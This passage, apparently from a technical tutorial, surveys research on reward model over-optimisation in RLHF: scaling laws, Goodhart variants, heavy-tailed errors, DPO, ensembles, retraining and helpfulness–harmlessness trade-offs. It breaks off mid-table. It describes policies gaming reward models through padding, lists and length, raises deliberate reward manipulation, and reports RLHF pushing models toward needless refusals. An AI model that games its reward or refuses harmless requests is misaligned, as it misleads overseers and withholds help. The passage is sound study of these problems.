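Ten samples give 83 percent of the greatest possible gain, so a developer who doesn't know exactly where the peak lies loses little by stopping short of it.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

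d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β exp(α/β − 1)

The exponential makes this peak very sensitive to the coefficients. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. If β drops by a fifth, to 0.4, the peak moves to 20 nats, and at β = 0.25 it is at 403 nats. A small error in the fitted β can therefore put the predicted peak far from the true one.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peak gold rewards. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and β fell as the proxies grew. Before training a larger proxy, a developer can therefore estimate the best gold reward it would allow.

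More comparisons also helped, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Collecting more comparisons lowered the loss far more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought it to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

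Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, although a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner.

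KL divergence grows very differently under the two optimisation methods. In best-of-n, it grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, and both the gains and the later losses came at much larger divergences than with best-of-n. A safe number of nats for one method is therefore not a useful limit for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

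Most of the PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy settled closer to the reference policy. At any given divergence, the proxy reward was higher but the gold reward was the same, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

They are less sure of this result than of the others, because it may depend on hyperparameters, the training settings that developers choose by hand. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, wrote in an online discussion that the effect had not appeared with some other settings, although it had appeared again in other environments. He guessed that runs with a heavier penalty need many more steps to drift the same distance and that something odd happens during the extra steps.

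### Why noise alone doesn't explain the decline

Suppose that the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus random noise, and that the noise is independent of the gold reward. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then also selects for lucky noise. If both quantities follow normal distributions and average zero, an answer with proxy reward c has an expected gold reward of

c × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

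where Var is the variance. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, half of any apparent gain is real. Gao and colleagues also proved an approximate version for small, bounded noise. In either case the fraction is positive, so a higher proxy reward always means a higher expected gold reward. Noise of this kind makes the gains smaller than they look but never produces a decline.

The formula for the optimal policy leads to the same conclusion. Its exponential term is a product of one factor for the gold reward and one for the noise. If the two are independent, the policy shifts towards better answers exactly as it would without noise. Optimising the noise still adds to the KL divergence, so the policy improves less within a fixed KL limit. In Gao and colleagues' laws, this would lower α but leave β at zero.

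The decline must therefore come from errors that are related to quality. Here is a simple case. Describe each answer by one feature, such as its level of detail, on a scale where the reference policy's answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the proxy reward equals this feature, z, while the gold reward is 0.71z − 0.125z². For ordinary answers, with z between −1 and 1, the squared term is small and the proxy is nearly right. Optimisation then shifts the average of z to √2 × d, and the average gold reward changes by

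d − 0.25d²

This is the best-of-n law with α = 1 and β = 0.25. A reward model can therefore produce the whole rise and fall just by learning a straight line from ordinary answers, where the truth curves slightly. The example doesn't explain why reinforcement learning follows a formula with a logarithm, and Gao and colleagues don't derive either law.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal.

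Regressional Goodhart is the effect of independent noise. It occurs whenever the measure is inexact, so no choice of measure avoids it entirely.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The measure may have been too simple all along, like the straight line in the example above, or the underlying process may change. For instance, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. It adds that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change abruptly.

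Causal Goodhart results from acting on a measure that is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. A policy can then add words without adding information. For the egg prompt, answer B is longer than A because it adds a fact, while C is longer because of padding.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A language model would cause adversarial Goodhart if it deliberately manipulated its reward model.

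Gao and colleagues use this taxonomy to interpret their coefficients. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, so they attribute the gap between its slope and the smaller α to regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. They expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data, and they considered their models too weak to produce adversarial effects. The laws might therefore fail for a policy capable of deliberate manipulation.

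If this interpretation is right, retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would reduce the losses associated with β but not the regressional shortfall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

The division between the coefficients may be too neat, however. When a reader questioned whether the effects separate so cleanly, leogao replied that independent, well-behaved noise does separate cleanly, but that the rest is "a bit blurry".

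### The heavy-tail argument

The argument that noise causes no decline depends on the noise being well-behaved. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine what happens when a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a penalty on KL divergence stops the policy from exploiting these errors.

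The answer depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. A normal distribution has a light tail, while a distribution in which the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ has a heavy tail.

If the reference policy's errors have this 1/x³ tail, an error above 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. Suppose a new policy makes such errors once in a thousand answers and keeps the relative probabilities of all other answers the same. Its average error is higher by about 1 or more, since one answer in a thousand has an error above 1,000. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.013 nats, because the policy is unchanged 99.9 percent of the time. If the new policy instead makes errors above a million once in a million answers,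 the average error rises by the same amount with a KL divergence of less than 0.00003 nats.

This trick fails with an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x). Errors above 1,000 are so rare that making them occur once in a thousand answers takes about 1 nat, and moving further into the tail doesn't reduce that amount.

With heavy tails, some policies have an extremely high proxy reward and almost no drift. If true quality has a light tail, a policy so close to the reference can't be much better than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for the optimal policy also fails, because Z, the number that makes the probabilities add up to one, becomes infinite.

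They also studied a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. The table lists the assumptions behind each result.

| Method | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Proxy reward has a heavy tail, true quality a light one; independence not needed | Some policies combine a very high proxy reward and almost no drift with no real improvement |
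| KL penalty | Error and quality have light tails and are independent; quality has no upper limit | Quality grows without limit as the penalty shrinks |
| Rising threshold | Error and quality are independent; error has a heavy tail, and quality a sufficiently lighter one | Average quality returns to its starting level |
| Rising threshold | Error and quality are independent; error has a tail lighter than any exponential; quality has no upper limit | Average quality grows without limit |

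Catastrophic Goodhart makes optimisation useless, but it doesn't make answers worse than before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case weak and the harmful case strong. In their model too, which case occurs depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. The smaller model's scores for random text also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none that a policy could exploit with only a small KL divergence from the original model. Using the best sequence in 1 percent of answers would require a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average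 reward by less than 0.03.

These tests give some reassurance about the two models, but the researchers couldn't search every possible text, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving it. No reward model with a limited input length has an infinite tail, so the practical question is whether its largest errors are big enough and common enough for a policy to find. Developers can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward, but a cap can do harm where huge values are real, as with a stock-trading agent's profits.

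If ordinary reward models have light tails, heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and quality. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

Kwa and colleagues also show that unbiased errors can do damage. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exactly right for answers whose quality is below −1 or above 1, but for middling answers it has a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance 4. If we select only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a very high threshold, almost all of them will be middling answers with large positive errors, because such errors are far more common than answers of exceptional quality. They say that the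 average quality of the selected answers approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but it approaches 1, because answers near the top of the middling range need smaller errors to pass the threshold. With either limit, average quality stops improving however high the proxy reward goes.

### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a policy on comparisons without first training a reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

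r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

where β is again the coefficient of the penalty for drift. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves

−log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(other)/π₀(other)))

A developer can minimise this directly. The policy serves as its own reward model, so one might hope that removing the separate proxy would also remove over-optimisation.

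Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found over-optimisation in DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logarithmic loss with other functions. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and tried seven values of the penalty strength β for each method. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the model's win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. With a weak penalty, models often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

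Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as the logarithmic one, so these win rates give no reason to prefer either.

The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. In DPO the policy and the reward model are the same network, so a smaller policy also means a smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues found that smaller reward models do worse, so these results are compatible with their other finding that policy size hardly mattered.

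Answer length was part of the problem, and the smaller models' implicit rewards followed it more closely. But when Rafailov and colleagues corrected for length, the decline remained and may have worsened.

They attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose that, for the egg prompt, one labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody judges C. The DPO loss is smallest when the policy keeps the odds between A and B at their reference value of 5 to 4. The reference policy does this, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for A, B and C. So does a policy with probabilities of 0.005, 0.004 and 0.991, which almost always gives C, the answer nobody judged. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible answers, so many such solutions exist. In a small artificial problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability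 to sequences absent from the data.

### Replications with larger models

Two studies from 2026 repeat the basic design with newer models. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model based on Llama 3.3 and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to find the formula for data size that Gao and colleagues had not found.

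They propose that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The limit from K is the square-root relationship between gain and drift. The limit from M has a simple explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so if they reveal nothing about any other answer, a policy can do no better than choose the best of those 2M. The expected maximum of independent normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

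Collecting more data therefore helps only a little. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises log M from 10.3 to 12.6, which increases the gain by about 11 percent if K is not the limit. The permitted drift should also grow only with log M, because allowing more risks over-optimisation and allowing less wastes data.

The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the experiments, including some with noisy labels, and it held for best-of-n as well as for a policy shifted directly towards high rewards. However, the theory behind it treats the rewards of different answers as independent, whereas a real reward model is useful because it generalises from some answers to others. The formula also doesn't account for Gao and colleagues' finding that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

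*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied creative writing. Its gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes, and it was right 79 percent of the time. The gold judge then labelled data for smaller judges, which were generative reward models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others gave only the answer. The researchers trained policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and the small judge picks the winners.

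Over-optimisation could be severe. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460. These are Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, as in chess. On the usual scale, a 300-point gap means the higher-rated side wins about 85 percent of the time. By step 460, a policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge was rated higher, at 542.

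At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of stories more often than the answer-only judges did. But the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons, with a peak of 961 at 4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal test losses hold up equally well under optimisation. This result makes it doubtful that the same is true across different kinds of judge. Larger answer-only judges helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

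The conclusion that reasoning makes a judge worse for training is uncertain, because the answer-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO. The gold judge was also an answer-only model trained with supervised fine-tuning, so the answer-only proxies may share some of its errors, which would favour them in the comparison. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

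### What a stand-in for people cannot show

Neither of the 2026 studies collected fresh human judgments, but older evidence shows the same rise and fall when people judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues optimised summaries to different degrees against an early version of their reward model. People judged that the summaries improved at first and then got worse. With further optimisation, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

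The size of the effect is less certain, because a gold model and its proxies may share errors. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 and warn that correlation between reward models might make the synthetic results misleading. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the pothole above the usual answer, a sponge. If a gold model overrates padding as much as the proxy does, padded answers count as improvements, and people might start to object before the measured turning point.

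The gold model may also become less reliable as optimisation proceeds, because it was trained on comparisons of ordinary answers and a heavily optimised policy produces unusual ones. Part of a measured decline or gain could then be the gold model's extrapolation error. Raychev and colleagues make this point about their judge, whose 79 percent agreement with Reddit votes applies only to stories written by people.

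Human labels are also noisier than those of Gao and colleagues' gold model, which labelled the same pair the same way every time. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on only about 73 percent of comparisons. With noisy labels, a proxy would probably need more than 2,000 comparisons to learn anything useful. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier and they went back to fixed labels.

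The largest omission from a synthetic gold standard is the gap between what people choose and what they want. In leogao's account, a policy can go wrong because the reward model is less valid on unfamiliar answers, because it fits the labels imperfectly, or because the labels themselves don't reflect what people intended. A synthetic gold standard leaves out the third cause because its labels are true by definition. Gao and colleagues give the example of a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on those people's judgments would have scored the hand highly, so the experiment would have recorded a success.

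## Several reward models for the same preference

Developers combine reward models for two reasons. They may want the policy to pursue several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and train a reward model for each. Or they may have a single aim but distrust any one estimate of it, so they train an ensemble, a set of reward models that all predict the same preference, and combine the models' scores.

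If one reward model scores helpfulness and another scores safety, an answer can rightly get 4 from one and 0 from the other. But if both estimate the same preference on the same scale and their scores differ, at least one of them is wrong. A large difference is then a sign that the models can't score the answer reliably, and an ensemble can use the disagreement to make the policy more cautious.

### Three rules for combining the scores

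Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and answer B gets 4.0, 3.5 and 0.2. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compare three ways to turn such scores into one reward. The mean rule averages them. The worst-case rule takes the lowest. The variance-penalised rule computes

mean − λ × variance

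where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The variance is 0.007 for A and 2.84 for B. The last column of the table uses the formula for the optimal policy with β = 1.

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Odds of B against A are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.57 | 1.76 |
| Worst case | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
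| Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.43 |

B has the higher mean score, although one reward model scores it far below A. A policy trained on the mean can therefore exploit a large error in a single reward model. Under the worst-case rule, A scores higher. This rule gives an answer too high a reward only if every reward model overestimates it, but a single model that wrongly gives a good answer a low score can cause it to be rejected. The scores alone don't show whether the third reward model's low score for B reflects a fault in B or an error in the model.

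The variance-penalised rule selects B if λ is below 0.20 and A if it is above. This threshold depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so the threshold falls to 0.10.

The worst-case and variance-penalised rules also need all the members to share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. The third reward model could equally well have scored both answers five points higher, giving 6.9 for A and 5.2 for B. B's mean score would still be higher by the same margin, but the lowest scores would be 2.0 for A and 3.5 for B, so the worst-case rule would choose B instead of A.

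*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a sum-to-zero penalty like Hong and colleagues', but applies it to each pair of answers instead of a whole batch. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, calls such centring crucial and often overlooked.

### Five reward models that differ only in their random seed

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same comparisons with the same settings. The members differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring head and the order of the data.

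Human labellers often disagree, so the researchers also ran a version with 25 percent of the gold model's labels flipped at random. They optimised the policy with best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500, and with 3,000 steps of PPO.

For best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules raised the final gold reward by up to about 30 percent over the average single reward model. With flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75 percent. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no over-optimisation with or without flipped labels, but the mean over-optimised when labels were flipped.

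PPO was harder to control. Without a penalty for drift, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a penalty of β = 0.2 to avoid over-optimisation, which lowered the gold reward substantially.

The members' disagreement during PPO helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20 percent under the variance-penalised rule with λ = 0.1. Optimising the mean led the policy to answers that some members overrated. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little.

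These results probably overstate the benefit of ensembles, because the label errors are random flips. Random flips follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual pairs, and networks with different seeds will presumably do this in different ways. Real labellers also make systematic errors, such as preferring longer answers. All five networks can learn such a preference, and they will then agree on it.

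### Errors that all the members share

Suppose each reward model in an ensemble gives a score equal to the true quality plus an error shared by all the models and an individual error independent of the others' individual errors. Averaging k models divides the variance of the individual errors by k but leaves the shared error unchanged. If the shared error accounts for 80 percent of the error variance, an ensemble of five reduces the total variance by 16 percent, and no ensemble can reduce it by more than 20 percent.

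The cautious rules don't help with the shared part either. In the egg example, suppose every member overrates the padded answer C by two points. C's mean and lowest scores both rise by two, and the variance stays the same.

This calculation treats errors as random, but optimisation favours answers with large errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), which studies when averaging evaluators can help, therefore does not claim that covariance (how much errors vary together) fully models adversarial optimisation.

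To measure how much of the error came from the shared starting network, Eisenstein and colleagues repeated pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage, in which a network learns from a large body of ordinary text. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the initial weights and which sample of the text the network saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task at each size.

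On ordinary test comparisons, the reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the 3-billion-parameter models had an average accuracy of 71.4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when they scored the same 16 summaries, two reward models from the same pretraining run gave the highest score to the same summary only 57 percent of the time, and two from different runs did so only 40 percent of the time.

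Reward models also overestimated the quality of the summaries they chose. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points higher than a random one. The difference was 1.96 points under other reward models from the same pretraining run and 1.68 under those from different runs, about a quarter less than the original 2.21. An ensemble built from a single pretraining run, like Coste and colleagues', would have revealed less than half of this overestimate.

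Ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained with different seeds. Each single reward model or ensemble chose the best of 64 summaries, and a larger T5 reward model compared that choice with a summary from the unoptimised policy. The chosen summary won 85.3 percent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 percent with an ensemble from one pretraining run, and 90.0 percent with an ensemble from five runs.

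The next table shows results from reinforcement learning on conversations with an assistant, using the smallest reward models (220 million parameters) and the mean rule. The numbers are average scores from the larger reward model.

| Penalty for drift (β) | Single reward model | Five, same pretraining run | Five, different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
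| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a heavy penalty, the ensembles made little difference. As the penalty weakened, over-optimisation appeared first and was worst with the single reward model, but it eventually appeared even with the ensemble from different pretraining runs. That ensemble worked with a weaker penalty but still needed one. Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. At 3 billion parameters, the score for the ensemble from different pretraining runs was still rising at β = 0.01.

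The choice of rule made little difference in these experiments, and the mean usually did as well as any other rule. Coste and colleagues got a different result, perhaps because they flipped a quarter of the labels and selected from up to 12,500 answers instead of 64. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the cautious rules did slightly better with their smallest reward models on summaries, where individual members were presumably less reliable.

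The larger T5 judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, was not trained on these comparisons and detected more over-optimisation.

### What the policies learned to exploit

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for changes in the policies' answers that every member of the ensemble rewarded. In the human data for the conversation task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training with three of the five individual reward models, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. The same happened with the ensemble, even though its members came from different pretraining runs.

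Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences. In a third task, the reward measured whether a summary of a news article was factually consistent with it. The policies learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Ensembles helped only slightly here, and varying the pretraining seed made little difference.

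Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data but underestimate it far away, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The earlier straight-line example, with a proxy reward of z and a true quality of 0.71z − 0.125z², shows how this can happen. Suppose that each member learns a line with a slightly different slope, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of s. The variance of their scores is s²z², so the variance-penalised reward is

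z − λs²z²

This has the same shape as the true quality. With λ = 0.5, the curved term would be exactly right if s were 0.5. But networks trained on the same plentiful data will learn nearly the same slope, so s will be small. If s is 0.05, the penalty is a hundred times too small, and the reward keeps rising until z = 400, while the true quality peaks at about z = 2.8. More comparisons of ordinary answers would bring the slopes even closer together but would not make the line more accurate.

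### Shared networks and merged weights

A full ensemble takes a lot of computation because every model has to score every answer. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) puts three scoring heads on one shared network and uses the lowest score. In PPO runs with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, this achieved a gold reward similar to that of three separate networks, with less memory and training time. But all the heads use the same hidden state, so if it doesn't distinguish useful detail from padding, none of them can. Newer designs try to keep the heads different by adding randomness. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), which scores steps of reasoning, attaches a fixed random network to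 each of its 20 heads. This stops the heads from becoming identical but doesn't add information that the hidden state lacks.

Another approach is to average the members' weights instead of their scores, which leaves a single network to run. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) copy part of a reward model into eight "experts", train them so that different experts handle different inputs, then merge them back into one network. In PPO runs without a penalty for drift, the merged model gave higher gold rewards than four-member ensembles under all three rules, and those rewards declined only slightly late in training. The evidence comes from small models, though, and the best merged version of the same 1.1-billion-parameter model predicted only 57.6 percent of human choices on a test of helpfulness. Fu and Xue acknowledge that neither ensembles nor averaged weights can fundamentally prevent reward hacking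 when the members share biases.

### Retraining on the policy's new answers

Fresh comparisons can correct an error that all the members share, provided the labellers don't make the same error. Once a policy starts producing padded answers, people can compare them with better ones, and a new reward model can learn the difference. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this process with the same gold model that Coste and colleagues used. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

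In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a new reward model from the same initial network and then optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it with PPO. They compared several ways of reusing the data, reward models and policies from earlier rounds.

Over-optimisation decreased from round to round but never disappeared. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and it fell below zero. By the fourth round, when each round restarted from the original policy, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences, whichever way the researchers reused the data. The gap between proxy and gold reward also narrowed, though most methods improved little after the third round.

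Training the new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Part of this advantage may come from having more data, because a single round supplied only 1,000 comparisons, fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to learn much. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, which had the same amount of data, so that improvement must have come from the source of the answers.

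Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging either their scores or their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, both methods performed about as well as using the latest reward model alone, and all three approaches did worse than a single reward model trained on all the data.

One likely reason is that the members were trained on answers from different policies. The older members' training data did not include the kind of answers that later policies gave, so they provided little useful information where the latest reward model was most likely to fail. Each member was also trained on only one round's comparisons. Coste and colleagues had avoided this by training every member on the full dataset, because members trained on less data performed worse.

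The methods may not perform as similarly with larger reward models. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both improved substantially, and by the fourth round their results were close to those from training on all the data.

Retraining the reward model did not reliably repair a policy that had already over-optimised. The most robust approach was to restart from the original policy in every round. Continuing from the previous round's policy led to over-optimisation again in the second round, and the average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from a blend of the previous round's policy and the policy that round had started from worked better on average than continuing, but the runs that had over-optimised most still did not recover.

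## Combining a helpfulness reward with a harmlessness reward

A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model can give the same answer different scores that are both correct, unlike the members of an ensemble, so the developer has to decide how much each score should count. Developers and researchers have tried taking a weighted sum of the scores, switching between them, estimating the chance that an answer is both helpful and harmless, and maximising helpfulness subject to a limit on harm.

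### Why the two aims get separate models

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected separate comparisons for the two aims. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and picked the more harmful of the two.

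A reward model trained on only one of these datasets did much worse than chance on the other. Anthropic still trained a single model on a mixture of the two, and this worked better with larger models. Making harmlessness count ten times as much in the loss lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4 percent for a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5 percent for one with 52 billion.

Reinforcement learning then pushed the policy's harmlessness score to the top of the range in the data, while its helpfulness score could still rise. Refusing is easy to learn, and it scores well on every red-teaming prompt. The crowdworkers had picked out the worst answers, so the data contained little information about good replies to harmful requests, such as explaining why the request is dangerous. Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning.

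*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models that Meta trained for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta asked the safety annotators to write adversarial prompts and also to record whether each answer was safe. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness model matched annotators' choices 63.2 percent of the time and the safety model 56.2 percent. The gap was much smaller on the safety test set, where the safety model scored 64.5 percent and the helpfulness model 62.8 percent. The helpfulness model's training data included some of the safety comparisons.

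Separate questions are also easier for annotators. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had annotators check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The annotators then ranked the answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.5 percent on safety. When annotators gave a single overall preference instead, they agreed 61.7 percent of the time.

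In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. On 17 helpfulness tasks, the mixed models averaged 50.3 percent, almost as high as the helpfulness specialists' 51.3. They lost much more on safety. On a test called Do Not Answer, the harmlessness specialists judged 89 percent of the pairs correctly. Of the pairs that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got only 33 percent right.

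Tanwar and Atanasova traced part of the conflict to individual neurons. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. Copying these neurons' values from the helpfulness specialist into the mixed model pushed its behaviour in the opposite direction to copying them from the harmlessness specialist. Anthropic's results suggest that this interference would be weaker in larger models.

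Specialist reward models also have a weakness, because each scores responses on only one aim. On harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the harmlessness specialists scored a proper answer above a refusal only 6 percent of the time. A developer who trains two models therefore depends heavily on the rule that combines their scores.

### The weighted sum and the Pareto front

Suppose a user asks how burglars get past a cheap door lock, and the policy can give one of three answers: a full step-by-step guide, an overview of the lock's weaknesses with advice on fixing them, or a refusal. The table gives each answer's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, where zero means barely acceptable.

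| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full guide | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Overview | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Refusal | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The full guide has the highest sum, although it is the only answer below the acceptable level for harmlessness. Its lead of 2.5 points in helpfulness over the overview outweighs its deficit of 2 points in harmlessness. A weighted sum always allows such exchanges. The weight v in

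helpfulness + v × harmlessness

only sets the price, and the two scores have no common unit that would suggest a fair one.

Developers can try several weights and compare the resulting policies. The next table shows the policies for several weights, calculated from the formula for the optimal policy, assuming β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often.

| Weight v | Full guide | Overview | Refusal | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
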